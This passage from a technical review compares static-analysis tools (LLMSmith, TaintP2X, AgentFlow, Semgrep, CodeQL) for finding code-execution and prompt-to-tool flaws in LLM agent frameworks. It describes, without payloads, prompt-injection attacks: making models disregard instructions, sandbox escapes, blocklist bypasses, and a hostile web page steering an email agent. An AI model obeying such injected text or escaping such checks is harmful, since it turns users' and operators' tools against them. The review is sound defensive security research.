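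The calculator's call to `eval` would start with a score of 0.90 and appear as a warning. A recognised guard before the call would lower the score to 0.18 and hide the finding. One such guard is `isinstance`, a Python function that checks a value's type. On these figures alone, checking that the expression is a string would hide the flaw, even though a malicious expression is also a string. Agent Audit makes more than 20 other adjustments to reduce false alarms, so the actual result could differ.

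The team tested Agent Audit on its own benchmark, Agent-Vuln-Bench, which has 22 code samples containing 42 flaws that experts had marked. Some samples reproduce published vulnerabilities, including the one in LangChain's LLMMathChain, and others follow patterns the team had seen in production code. A finding counted only if it matched the flaw's file and line number, a much stricter standard than ClawAudit's.

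| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Flaws missed, as reported | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all 42 flaws found | 95.2% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

Bandit's reported counts add up to 37, not 42. The team gives its recall as 29.7%, which is 11 out of 37. Its recall is 26.2% when measured against all 42 flaws, as it was for the other two scanners. The team also credits Bandit with finding one flaw that neither Agent Audit nor the third scanner found, which is hard to explain. Agent Audit missed only two flaws, both in a sample made up of TypeScript and Markdown, and Bandit checks only Python.

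The mix of flaws in the benchmark matters more than these discrepancies. Ten of the 42 flaws are in MCP configurations, and 12 are exposed credentials, such as a password written into a file. Semgrep found none of the configuration flaws and one of the credentials. If the two groups do not overlap, it found nine of the other 20, or 45%, nearly twice its overall score. The overall score is therefore low partly because the benchmark tests a code scanner on files it does not interpret. That may be a fair test for a company choosing one tool to check everything before release, but it understates how well Semgrep analyzes agent code.

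The benchmark is also small, and it was written by the developers of Agent Audit, which has 57 rules for the benchmark's 42 flaws. Unlike the ClawAudit team, they do not report separate results for flaws held out while writing the rules. A score of 40 out of 42 shows the scanner detects the mistakes its developers had in mind, but gives little indication of how it would perform on a large, unfamiliar project. Agent Audit traces data only within a single function, while many flaws in LangChain and Langflow involve data that passes through several.

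### Tests by other teams

In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Agent Audit on two real projects in November. A manual check confirmed none of its findings in Langflow, where it had, for example, reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. In Aider, a coding assistant, the check confirmed three findings, among many false alarms.

Lv and colleagues compared Agent Audit with their own tool, so they had an interest in the result. Their tool, which runs the agent to confirm each suspected flaw, found 11 flaws in Langflow and eight in Aider. Agent Audit's recall can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many flaws the two projects contain. Even so, Agent Audit's three confirmed flaws in two large projects are a poor result for a scanner that found 95% of the flaws on its authors' benchmark.

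*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) also tested general-purpose scanners, using 32 confirmed flaws in MCP servers. In each flaw, a tool's arguments could reach a command, file, database or web request without an adequate check. A model normally writes those arguments, so these are mostly model-output flaws and complement the OpenClaw flaws, which are mostly ordinary. The team reviewed the findings and credited a scanner only when a finding matched the flaw.

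CodeQL detected 1 of the 32 flaws, Semgrep 8, and Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, 10. MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP servers, detected 11, and Hou and colleagues' own tool detected 30. They too tested their tool on a benchmark they had assembled, and every case in it was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms. But the general scanners' low scores agree with those in the other two tests, and this does not seem to depend on how strictly a hit is defined.

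Semgrep did best when the whole mistake was visible in one place, and failed to follow data through helper functions. CodeQL's default queries did not treat a tool's arguments as outside data. Recognising these arguments is difficult because developers declare tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 Python servers and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers. Only 54 of the Python servers and 30 of the others used the simplest method, attaching the declaration directly to the function. Many of the rest sent every request to one central handler, which then chose the function to run. Snyk Code already recognises tools declared through several popular MCP libraries, which partly explains why it did better than CodeQL and Semgrep, but it still missed 22 of the 32 flaws.

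*VIPER-MCP* (2026) suggests that CodeQL's single detection was due to its rules rather than its engine. It uses the CodeQL engine with 1,232 lines of queries written for MCP servers. The queries declare tool arguments as sources and list 367 dangerous functions as sinks, 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. They cover command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal.

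The developers used these queries to pick out suspicious paths in 39,884 server repositories, then ran the servers to test those paths and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. CodeQL can therefore trace data through this kind of software once someone has described where the data enters and what it must not reach. The count doesn't show how many flaws the queries missed.

### What the scanners have added since

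The ClawAudit comparison used CodeQL 2.23.5, dated 13 November 2025 (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.23.5*, 2025), which came before GitHub's prompt-injection queries for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. By July 2026, the default set had grown from 483 to 497 security queries across all languages (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.26.0*, 2026). The July release also recognises more of the functions that programs use to send prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

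Another change in the same release may help with agent frameworks written in Python. CodeQL can now track an object that one method stores and another uses later, even when the methods belong to related classes. Frameworks often store their tools and settings this way.

Semgrep has released 27 rules for AI security, which cover prompt injection, unrestricted tool use and data theft. Another 122 rules, for paying customers, look for malicious patterns in agent skills, packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. A further 186 rules only report where a codebase uses language models, which helps a company find AI features its security team did not know about. Semgrep says its rules cover five of OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, including improper output handling and excessive agency. A risk counts as covered if at least one rule addresses it, so coverage does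 not measure what share of the vulnerabilities the rules find.

Amazon has done the most to detect model-output flaws. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) describes new rules for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript that treat a model's reply as untrusted. The Python rule looks for replies that reach any of more than 35 dangerous operations, including `exec`, `eval`, operating-system commands, database queries and `pickle.loads`. Treating the reply as untrusted provides the source declaration needed to detect the calculator's flaw.

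The rule may still miss the calculator itself. The log lists ten providers and libraries whose replies the Python rule recognises. LangChain is not among them, although the JavaScript and TypeScript versions include it. An agent framework usually calls the model deep inside its library, and the developer's tool function receives only an ordinary parameter. A rule that matches direct calls to OpenAI or Anthropic would not flag that function.

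Neither ClawAudit nor Agent Audit reports how these newer rules perform. They would probably make only a small difference on OpenClaw's advisories, since most of the rules concern prompts and model replies, while the largest group of advisories concerns authorization. Finding a missing permission check requires knowing which operations in that particular program need one and which function performs it. The ClawAudit team had to work that out by reading 229 of OpenClaw's past advisories.

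## Tracing calls from a public function to code execution

Code execution flaws should be easier to find than missing permission checks, because the dangerous functions have the same few names everywhere, while finding a missing check requires knowledge of the particular program. Liu and colleagues were the first to search systematically for code execution flaws in agent frameworks, using a program they called LLMSmith. It found the PandasAI flaws described earlier and many of the others from 2023. The first version of their study, from September 2023, covered six frameworks. The version they presented at CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2024 covered eleven.

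A scanner such as Bandit could already have listed every direct call to `exec` or `eval` in these frameworks, but not shown which of them an outsider can trigger. LangChain had more than 1,600 Python files at the time, and the function that an application developer uses could be in a different file from the `exec` it reaches. LLMSmith searched for the chain of calls between the two.

### Backwards from `exec`

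The obvious way to find such a chain is to map every call in the framework and then look for a path. LLMSmith starts at the dangerous end instead and maps only the files it needs. For LangChain's data-frame agent, Liu and colleagues show a search that runs roughly as follows:

1. LLMSmith searches the text of LangChain's source code for `exec`. One of the files it finds defines the tool that runs Python.
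2. It builds a call graph of the matching files only. In the tool's file, the function that calls `exec` is `PythonAstREPLTool._run`.
3. It then looks for whatever calls `_run`. No line does so by name, so it looks for the code that creates the tool.
4. That code is in a second file, in `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which puts the tool into a new agent. Application developers call this function directly, so the chain now connects a public function to `exec`.
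5. In a third file, another public function, `create_csv_agent`, calls `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`. The published chain begins there.

The text search is crude, but it only selects files. The call graph then determines whether a file contains a real call, so a stray match adds a little time but does not by itself produce a false chain.

LLMSmith does not track what data travels along the chain. Liu and colleagues omitted this because tracing data through such large frameworks is slow and complicated, and the search left few enough chains to check by hand. They read each chain, then used the framework's documentation to write a program to test whether it could be exploited.

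### Calls that no line of code names

The third step is the hardest. A simplified framework shows the difficulty:

```python
class Tool:
    def run(self, text):
        return self._run(text)

class PythonTool(Tool):
    def _run(self, text):
        exec(text)

def make_agent():
    return Agent(tools=[PythonTool()])
```

The class `PythonTool` inherits the function `run` from its parent class, `Tool`. When the model outputs a tool request, the agent calls the tool's `run`, which calls `self._run`. If the tool is a `PythonTool`, that call runs the version of `_run` containing `exec`. The code doesn't name `PythonTool._run` explicitly, because the choice of `_run` depends on which object is present when the program runs. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit call.

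Connecting `self._run` to every `_run` in the framework would make every agent seem able to use every tool. LLMSmith instead treats creating an object as if it were calling the object's method. When the first version found no caller for a method (a function that belongs to a class), it looked for code that used the class. The published version also uses inheritance to identify the class's parents and children, finds where the framework creates an object of any of them, and continues backwards from there. In the example, the search jumps from `PythonTool._run` to `make_agent`.

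Child classes matter because they inherit methods. If a developer defined `ChartTool` as a child of `PythonTool` and did not replace `_run`, an agent with a `ChartTool` could reach the same `exec`.

This rule can report calls that the agent cannot make, because creating a tool does not prove that the agent can use it. It also misses implicit calls to functions that do not belong to a class. The chains in the study contained eight implicit calls, and LLMSmith missed two of them for this reason. The rule would probably also miss the call in the three-line calculator at the start, because `calculate` is a plain function that the framework looks up in a table.

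The paper reports the two misses out of eight as a false negative rate of 25%. That figure covers only implicit calls in chains the team knew about, so it does not measure LLMSmith's recall.

### Results from eleven frameworks

LLMSmith extracted 51 call chains, which began at 18 public functions. Liu and colleagues could use 44 of the chains to run arbitrary code. The other seven account for the 13.7% false positive rate in the paper's summary. The paper also gives a rate of 2.0%, which counts only the one chain that was itself incorrect. That error occurred because a renamed function had the same name as the one LLMSmith was searching for.

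The remaining six chains were accurate but harmless. In some, an attacker had no control over the text that reached the dangerous function. In others, the framework protected the execution, as Auto-GPT did by running the code in a container.

Liu and Li had earlier reported 44 chains in eight frameworks, 37 of them exploitable, in *LLM4Shell*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference. Both final totals are higher by seven, which matches the seven chains in MetaGPT, Vanna and langroid, so all seven seem to have been exploitable.

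From the 44 working chains, the team counted 20 vulnerabilities, 19 that allowed code execution and one that allowed reading and writing files. This is closer to a count of entry points than of faulty lines of code. LangChain's CSV agent and pandas agent count as two, although one calls the other and both end at the same `exec`. They also share a CVE number with the Spark agent. The 20 vulnerabilities produced only 13 new CVE numbers, partly because of such sharing. Three also had no CVE number when the paper appeared, and other researchers had found one of the 20 first. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

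Three of the 20 flaws did not depend on a typed request to a model. Two involved loading a file, and the third was in Langflow's code-validation endpoint. Because LLMSmith does not check where the text comes from, it can find an ordinary flaw as easily as one that involves model output, if both end at the same function.

### Comparison with a general call-graph tool

For comparison, the team ran PyCG, a general tool that builds call graphs of Python programs, with a limit of one hour per framework. LLMSmith also uses PyCG to analyse the files it selects, so the comparison tests LLMSmith's backward search and its extra rules for implicit calls.

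| Framework | Chains, LLMSmith | Chains, PyCG | Seconds, LLMSmith | Seconds, PyCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 15 | 0 | 4.4 | Timed out |
| LlamaIndex | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | Timed out |
| PandasAI | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Langflow | 11 | 5 | 4.6 | 31.0 |
| Pandas-llm | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Auto-GPT | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Griptape | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 41.7 |
| Lagent | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 0 | 23.4 | Timed out |
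| Vanna | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| langroid | 2 | 0 | 2.1 | Timed out |
| Total | 51 | 13 | 44.5 | |

PyCG found 13 chains, while LLMSmith found 51. Of the 38 chains PyCG missed, 24 were in the four frameworks it could not finish analyzing. It had produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours. In the seven frameworks it did finish, it found 13 of the 27 chains, so speed explains most of the gap but not all. PyCG was sometimes faster on the smallest frameworks, because there was little for LLMSmith to skip.

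The paper's introduction gives LLMSmith's total running time as 20.3 seconds, but the times in its table add up to 44.5 seconds, more than half of that for MetaGPT. Both totals are negligible compared with the hours people then spent checking the chains.

### Attacks on 51 live applications

A flaw in a framework harms someone only if an application exposes it. To find such applications, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for code that used any of six vulnerable functions from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI. The search returned 453 projects, whose descriptions contained 2,398 web addresses. Filtering left 157 addresses, of which 65 led to real applications. The team kept 24 that worked, were open to the public and used a vulnerable function.

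It also looked through online directories of AI applications for descriptions that resembled those of the projects it had found. This added 27 applications whose source code the team did not have when it chose them, for a total of 51. (The match with the 51 chains is a coincidence.)

The team first checked that the application worked, then that it ran code. A model can output a plausible result without running the program, so the team asked for calculations that a model of the time could not do unaided and required at least two correct answers out of three. If the application passed, the team tried to make it run a harmless system command. If a plain request failed, they tried to get around the model's instructions or the sandbox. In the last stages of the test, the team measured how much control an attacker could gain.

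Liu and colleagues exploited 17 of the 51 applications. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed a prompt-to-SQL attack.

| Outcome | Chosen from source code | Chosen from a description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Restricted what users could type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protected the execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
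| Other or unknown reasons | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Few of the 34 failed attacks are evidence of good security. Thirteen applications did not work and ten could not run code, so they could not be attacked. Excluding those 23, the team succeeded against 17 of 28 applications. Only five are known to have stopped the attack by restricting prompts or protecting code execution. Some of the unexplained failures may also be due to defenses, such as limits on the number of queries.

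Of the 16 applications that allowed code execution, seven required only a plain request. For another seven, the team had to get the model to disregard its instructions, and for the remaining two it had to escape a sandbox. In four cases the attacker could also gain administrator privileges on the server.

The team exploited 58% of the applications it had chosen from their source code, but only 11% of the others. It attributes the difference to being able to read the code and see whether there is a flaw and how to reach it. The selection method also contributed, because searching by description picked up nine applications that could not run code at all. With those and the broken applications removed, the team had still exploited 14 of the 16 chosen from source code and three of the 12 others.

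The team looked for applications likely to contain the flaw, and in 24 cases had already seen the vulnerable function in the code. So these percentages don't estimate how common the flaw was among language-model applications in general.

### Short chains and familiar functions

The flaws were simple. On average, a chain had a length of about four and spanned fewer than two files. In six of the eleven frameworks, every chain stayed within a single file. The longest chain, in Langflow, had a length of 12 and crossed five files. LLMSmith looked for only three dangerous functions at the end of a chain, all familiar ones: `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run` (which starts another program).

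Conventional analysis therefore recognised the danger easily. The frameworks were harder to analyse because they were large and chose functions at run time, but LLMSmith overcame both problems with modest additions to an existing tool, without modelling how a language model behaves. People still had to determine whether each chain was a flaw by checking whether an attacker could control the text at its end and whether any guard worked.

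### How LLMSmith performed in later tests

Three later teams tested LLMSmith on software that its developers had not used to build it, or on a wider range of flaws. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from LLMSmith's developers, tested it on 20 agent applications in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (2025). He, Wang and colleagues tested it on 35 publicly known flaws in *TaintP2X* (2026). *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested it on four agents that load skills, with the attacker's text inside a skill.

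| Software tested | Flaws in the reference set | Found by LLMSmith | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agent applications | 35 | 10 | 332 |
| Published flaws in frameworks and applications | 35 | 17 | Not reported |
| Four agents that load skills | 20 | 5 | 328 |

Each team compared LLMSmith with its own tool. In the first and last tests, the team's tool had already found all or nearly all of the flaws in the reference set, so it was bound to score high. LLMSmith's developers had also described their code as a research prototype that might have bugs. The reasons for the misses are still informative.

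Most misses occurred because the list of dangerous functions was too short. This caused 16 of the 25 misses in the first test and all 15 in the last. Lengthening the list would be easy, but each added function would bring more chains to check. The other nine misses in the first test were due to implicit calls and are much harder to fix.

Among the published flaws, LLMSmith found 17 of the 22 that involved running code and none of the 13 that involved databases, files or web requests, which it was not built to detect. The five code-execution flaws it missed include the one in LangChain that ran code through numexpr, whose `evaluate` function was not on the list. He and colleagues' own tool, which traces data from the model's reply, found 18 of the same 22 but missed the flaw in LangChain's data-frame agents, which LLMSmith caught. The comparison somewhat favors LLMSmith, because its developers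 had discovered at least six of the 22 themselves.

False alarms are a more serious problem. In the original study, 86% of chains were exploitable, but only 3% of LLMSmith's reports were real in the first of the later tests and 1.5% in the last. The teams behind those two tests counted raw reports, before the manual check that the method relies on. That check would still be feasible in the first test, with about 17 false alarms per application, but the last test had 82 per agent. The last test also counted a chain as real only if a skill could control what reached the dangerous function.

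The type of software probably also matters. The chains in the original study mostly ended in framework components built to run model-written code, so whoever influenced the model usually controlled what reached `exec`. A complete application also uses these functions for routine jobs, such as starting a helper program with a fixed command. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined a random sample of 83 dangerous calls in which their tool had found no flaw. In 78 of them, user input could not affect the data passed to the call.

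## Following untrusted data through the model to a tool

LLMSmith relied on people to check whose text reaches `exec`. Taint analysis could in principle automate this check. In an agent, however, the text passes through a model before reaching the dangerous operation, and most analysers stop tracking it at the model.

### Why the trace stops at the model

A taint analyser follows data through a function by reading the function's code. If the code is missing, the analyser needs a rule, called a summary, that states which inputs affect the result. For example, the summary for a function that joins two strings is that the result contains both. Analysts can write such summaries for GitHub's CodeQL when a program depends on a library stored elsewhere.

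Nobody can write an exact summary of how data flows through a model call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) writes the call as o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), where the program fills the gaps in a template T with the values p₁ to pₙ and the model M returns the output o. Depending on the template, the same document placed in a gap may come back word for word, be reduced to a yes or no, or have no effect on the output.

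Analysers therefore fall back on a default. According to Xu and colleagues, CodeQL and Semgrep normally drop the taint at the call, so they treat the reply as clean and miss any flaw that depends on it. Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, instead assumes that an unknown function passes taint from its arguments to its result, according to Pyre's documentation.

### Two remedies and their false alarms

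One remedy is to treat every model reply as a source, so that o is always tainted. This requires no knowledge of the prompt and also covers harmful code that a model writes by mistake. But it also flags, for example, a nightly job that sends the model a fixed prompt no outsider can change.

The other remedy is to carry taint through the call, so that o is tainted if any of p₁ to pₙ is. The nightly job then causes no alarm. However, somebody has to declare every untrusted input. If a prompt includes files from a shared folder that nobody has marked as untrusted, the analyser treats the reply as untainted. The method is also coarse, because an analyser without access to the call's internals cannot determine which part of the result the input affected. Pysa therefore taints the whole result, according to Pyre's documentation.

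Xu, Cheng and colleagues measured an extreme version of this second assumption. They took 353 pairs from 62 Python files. Each pair was a value in a prompt and a dangerous operation in the same file. Three reviewers judged that in 110 of these pairs, an attacker's text could travel from the value through the model to the operation. Flagging all 353 pairs therefore gives 100% recall and 31.2% precision.

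That precision makes the assumption look worse than it is, because many of the false alarms concern replies that never reach the operation in question. A taint analyser could often rule these out by tracing the reply. Only 30 of the pairs involved a value that the model was labelled as having ignored, and the reviewers still judged four of those dangerous.

The team's own tool, PRISM, works in two steps. Three language models first label what happened to each value, and PRISM drops the values that did not affect the output. Another language model then traces the reply through the code. When GPT-5.5 did the tracing, precision rose to 72.5% and recall was 93.6%. When GPT-5.5 answered the whole question at once, it found only 39.1% of the dangerous pairs. Most of PRISM's advantage probably comes from tracing the reply separately, since the first step had few values to remove.

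*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later tool, uses the model's internal computation instead of asking other models for labels. It measures how much attention an open model gives each value while producing an output. A trained classifier then predicts which values reached the output. On calls from 2,103 families of code repositories, 12 to 14% of the values did not reach the output. Sightline removed 43.9% to 65.6% of these, depending on the model, and lost about 1% of the real flows. Overall, it removed fewer than one value in ten from the analysis.

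Using such filters to clear a program before release would be risky. Both teams judged recorded calls, mostly with plausible everyday values, and a hostile value may affect the model's output even when an everyday one does not. The Sightline team proved that this can happen in principle, using an example in which the model gives almost no attention to a value, yet a different value in the same place changes the output.

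PRISM's test on six OpenClaw flaws has a similar limit. PRISM correctly cleared all six patched versions because the model ignored or refused the attack text after each fix, but a differently worded attack might still have worked.

The filter makes more sense while an agent is running, because the actual text is known. In replayed attacks on an agent that used the Qwen3-8B model, each tool call was labelled with the origins of its inputs. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a rule that blocked risky calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls. When searching source code, it is safer to assume that the model may use everything it reads.

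### TaintP2X: the reply as a source

TaintP2X, which He and colleagues built on Pysa, starts from the first remedy and then tries to remove the false alarms. They gave it a list of 97 functions that return model output, 49 from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and 48 from libraries such as LangChain that wrap the providers' functions.

Developers often write their own wrappers. A program might define `ask(question)`, which adds instructions, calls OpenAI and returns the text. TaintP2X finds the listed call inside `ask`, extracts the surrounding code and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to determine whether `ask` is also a source. If so, TaintP2X adds `ask` to the list.

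The sinks are 236 functions that run code or commands, open files, query databases or make network requests. TaintP2X traces forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and keeps the functions that both searches reach. It then checks that data can flow along the path.

DeepSeek-V3 also filters the results in two steps. It first checks whether a user can influence the prompt, and discards the path if the prompt consists only of fixed text. This provides some of the benefit of the second remedy, but only roughly, because any prompt built from a function's parameters counts as controllable, even if only the developer calls that function. It then checks whether the guards on the path work.

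To test the parts separately, the team ran several versions on 4,772 GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars:

| Version | Paths reported | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed model functions only | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| Developers' wrappers added | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| Guard check added | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Prompt check added (full version) | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68% |

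The two filters removed 132 false alarms, but the number of real paths also fell by 17, from 95 to 78. He and colleagues count only four real paths as lost, which does not fit these totals. Whichever figure is right, the filters make the list much shorter but also remove some real flaws. Many of the remaining false alarms came from functions that resembled model calls, ways of starting a program that an attacker could not exploit, and checks that happen only at run time.

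TaintP2X found 27 (77%) of the 35 published flaws described earlier. It found 18 that involved running code, all four that involved files, four of the seven that involved databases and one of the two that involved web requests.

Two of its discoveries show why the guard check is useful, because a scanner that accepted guards without checking whether they worked would have missed both flaws. AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI, runs Python that a model writes, after checking it against a list of forbidden names. As with PALChain, the list was incomplete, and the researchers used an unlisted function to create a file on the host. The coding assistant gpt-engineer was meant to keep a model's edits inside one folder by putting the folder's name in front of every path. It did not first work out where the path led, so a path that went up through the parent folders could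 lead outside the permitted one.

In the repositories as a whole, He and colleagues list 101 paths in 75 projects. They do not explain why this total differs from the 114 in their test of the separate parts. Of these 101 paths, 74 run code or commands, 15 open files, nine make web requests, two attach data to emails and one queries a database. The researchers submitted 40 issues to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. They did not submit the others, mainly because the danger was already documented, the impact was low or the code was only a test or demonstration.

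The low confirmation rate, 7 out of 40, is a poor measure of precision because some maintainers never answer and others regard running model-written code as a feature. The team's judgement that 78 of 114 paths were real is more informative, although it lacks the maintainers' agreement.

### Connections that exist only in the framework

TaintP2X works best when a program's own code receives the model's reply and passes it on. In a program built on an agent framework, the framework often handles the reply and runs the tool itself, so a trace through the developer's code finds no path from the reply to the tool.

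In July 2026, Wang and colleagues described AgentFlow, which they designed to recover these connections. It covers Python programs written with five frameworks: LangChain (including LangGraph), the OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. It recognises 143 of their constructs, such as the line that registers a tool, and converts each one into facts like "this agent may call this tool". An existing analyser, YASA, helps it trace each name in a tool list back to its definition.

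AgentFlow combines these facts into an Agent Dependency Graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies. A control policy is a check on what an agent does, such as asking a person for approval. For a program P, the full graph consists of three graphs with the same nodes:

ADG(P) = ⟨ACDG(P), ACFG(P), ADFG(P)⟩

- The component graph (ACDG) records what belongs together, such as an agent and its prompt, model, tools and memory. Its links have no direction.
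- The control-flow graph (ACFG) records what can run next. An agent can start a tool or hand over to another agent, either directly or through a control policy.
- The data-flow graph (ADFG) records where information can go. Prompts flow into agents, agents supply arguments to tools, and tools return results. Agents also send one another messages, and they write to and read from memory.

The graph includes everything the program's structure allows. If an agent has five tools, the graph contains a control link to each, because nobody can predict which one the model will call.

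### A research agent that can send email

Wang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a program that searches for news and notifies somebody by email. It has two agents. ResearchAgent can search the web, and OpsAgent can send email. In simplified form, the important lines are:

```python
send_email = HostedMCPTool(require_approval="always")

ops_agent = Agent(tools=[send_email])
research_agent = Agent(tools=[web_search],
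                       handoffs=[handoff(ops_agent)])

Runner.run(research_agent, request, session=session)
```

An ordinary call graph of this code shows the program creating a tool and two agents, declaring a handoff and starting the runner. It shows no call to `web_search`, and nothing that leads from one agent to the other or to an email. AgentFlow adds the missing links:

| Code | Links added to the graph |
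|---|---|
| `tools=[web_search]` | Control from ResearchAgent to the search tool, an argument going in and a result coming back |
| `handoff(ops_agent)` | Control and a message from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent |
| `session=session` | Data from ResearchAgent to the shared memory, and from there to OpsAgent |
| `tools=[send_email]` | Arguments from OpsAgent to the email tool, and a result coming back |
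| `require_approval="always"` | Control from OpsAgent to an approval check, and from the check to the email tool |

The approval check is its own node in the control-flow graph. Without the check, the graph would link OpsAgent directly to the email tool. In the paper's notation, that direct transfer would be (OpsAgent, ⊥, SendEmail), where ⊥ means no policy applies. The program instead has (OpsAgent, ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail), which AgentFlow turns into two links, OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy and ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail.

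The data links show how a stranger could influence the email. The search tool returns a web page to ResearchAgent, whose message to OpsAgent may repeat instructions from the page. OpsAgent then chooses the email's recipient and text. The developer didn't design either agent to obey web pages, and neither agent's definition looks dangerous by itself.

### The prompt-to-tool query

To look for risky programs, AgentFlow searches the graph for a prompt source p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions:

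1. Data can flow from p to a, in one or more steps. Call the set of such pairs R_pa.
2. Control can pass from a to c, in one or more steps. Call the set of such pairs R_ac.
3. Agent a itself supplies arguments to c, so the data-flow graph contains the link a → c. Call the set of such links E_arg.

In symbols, the query returns

P2T(P) = {(p, a, c) : (p, a) ∈ R_pa, (a, c) ∈ R_ac, (a, c) ∈ E_arg}

In the email program, let p be the user's request. It flows to ResearchAgent and then, through the message or the shared memory, to OpsAgent, so (request, OpsAgent) is in R_pa. OpsAgent can reach the email tool through the approval check, so (OpsAgent, SendEmail) is in R_ac. OpsAgent also writes the tool's arguments, so the same pair is also in E_arg. The query therefore returns (request, OpsAgent, SendEmail).

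ResearchAgent also meets the first two conditions, because control can pass from it to the email tool through OpsAgent. It fails the third because it never writes the email's arguments. The query returns the agent that operates the tool, even when the untrusted text entered the program elsewhere.

The query ignores two details in the graph. It starts from prompts, so it does not name the web page as a source, although the page's text follows the same route from ResearchAgent onwards. It also reports the path despite the approval check, because control can still reach the tool if a person approves the call. A stricter query could leave out paths where the tool can only be reached through an approval. That would shorten the list, but it would assume that the person reads each email carefully before approving it.

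### What AgentFlow found in 5,399 projects

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on AgentZoo, a collection of 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that use one of the five frameworks. AgentFlow reported at least one path in 238 projects, or 4.4%. It reported 4,357 paths in total, about 18 per affected project, so counting paths would make the problem look far more widespread than counting projects does.

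| Framework | Projects | With a reported path | Share | Constructs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% | 27 |
| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% | 15 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% | 48 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% | 22 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% | 31 |

These shares do not measure how safe each framework is, because AgentFlow can report a path only if it recognises the constructs that form it. CrewAI has both the lowest share and the fewest recognised constructs. Developers may also use the frameworks for different kinds of work.

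The most common danger was sending information out of the program, which was possible in 129 of the 238 projects. File access was possible in 74, database queries in 42, and running code or commands in 41, with some projects counted more than once. In TaintP2X's results, by contrast, nearly three quarters of the paths led to running code or commands. The two tools searched different collections and used different lists of dangerous operations, so neither result shows how common each danger is overall.

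AgentFlow takes a median of 14 seconds per project, which is fast enough for searches of this size. It also finds many more connections than Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz, two earlier tools that read agent code. On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found 1,222 data-flow links, while the other two found none because they do not look for them.

### Why 25 of the 27 false alarms had a real path

Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of AgentFlow's reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, untrusted data could reach the tool, but the researchers judged that the tool could not do enough harm. Thirteen of these tools could read local files but not change or delete them, seven could only read from a database, and five were calculators limited to arithmetic. The graph was therefore right in 98 of the 100 reports. Most of the mistakes came from the list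 of sensitive tools, which did not distinguish between opening a file to read it and opening it to overwrite it.

The calculators are clearly false alarms. The other 20 are debatable, because reading can be harmful too, as it was in Langflow's profile-picture flaw. If all 20 counted as real, precision would be 93% instead of 73%. The right figure depends on what each file or database contains, which AgentFlow does not examine.

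### Why these figures do not give a recall

The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but in which AgentFlow had reported no flaws. AgentFlow had missed a flaw in nine of them. The causes included developers' own wrappers around commands, tools that a program attaches at runtime, and some of LangGraph's ways of connecting tools to an agent's state.

It is tempting to add the 73 real reports to the nine misses and compute a recall of 73 out of 82, or 89%. That would be valid only if the reported and unreported groups were the same size. If AgentFlow correctly reported R flawed agents, and N agents with privileged tools went unreported, then

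recall ≈ R ÷ (R + 0.09 × N)

Wang and colleagues do not give N, and AgentFlow's recall depends heavily on it. Suppose R is 300. If N is 1,000, AgentFlow missed about 90 flawed agents and its recall is 77%. If N is 10,000, it missed about 900 and its recall is 25%. The calculation also mixes units, because R counts reports, the misses are counted in agents, and one agent can appear in several reports. Only 100 agents were checked, so the true share of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

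### From a path to an exploit

A reported path means that the program's structure lets text from a prompt influence a sensitive tool. For an attack to succeed, an outsider also has to control that text, which may not be the case if the developer is the only user. The model then has to follow the attacker's instructions. In a program with two agents, the instructions also have to survive when the first agent rewrites them in its message to the second.

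AgentFlow does not trace data inside a tool, so it cannot detect when an email function accepts only addresses from the company's own directory. Wang and colleagues suggest combining it with conventional taint analysis to trace that data, and with tests that run the agent along the suspected path. They judged 73 reports to be real by reading code, but reading the email program's code is not enough to tell whether a hostile web page would actually get OpsAgent to write to a stranger.

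## Running the agent to confirm a suspected flaw

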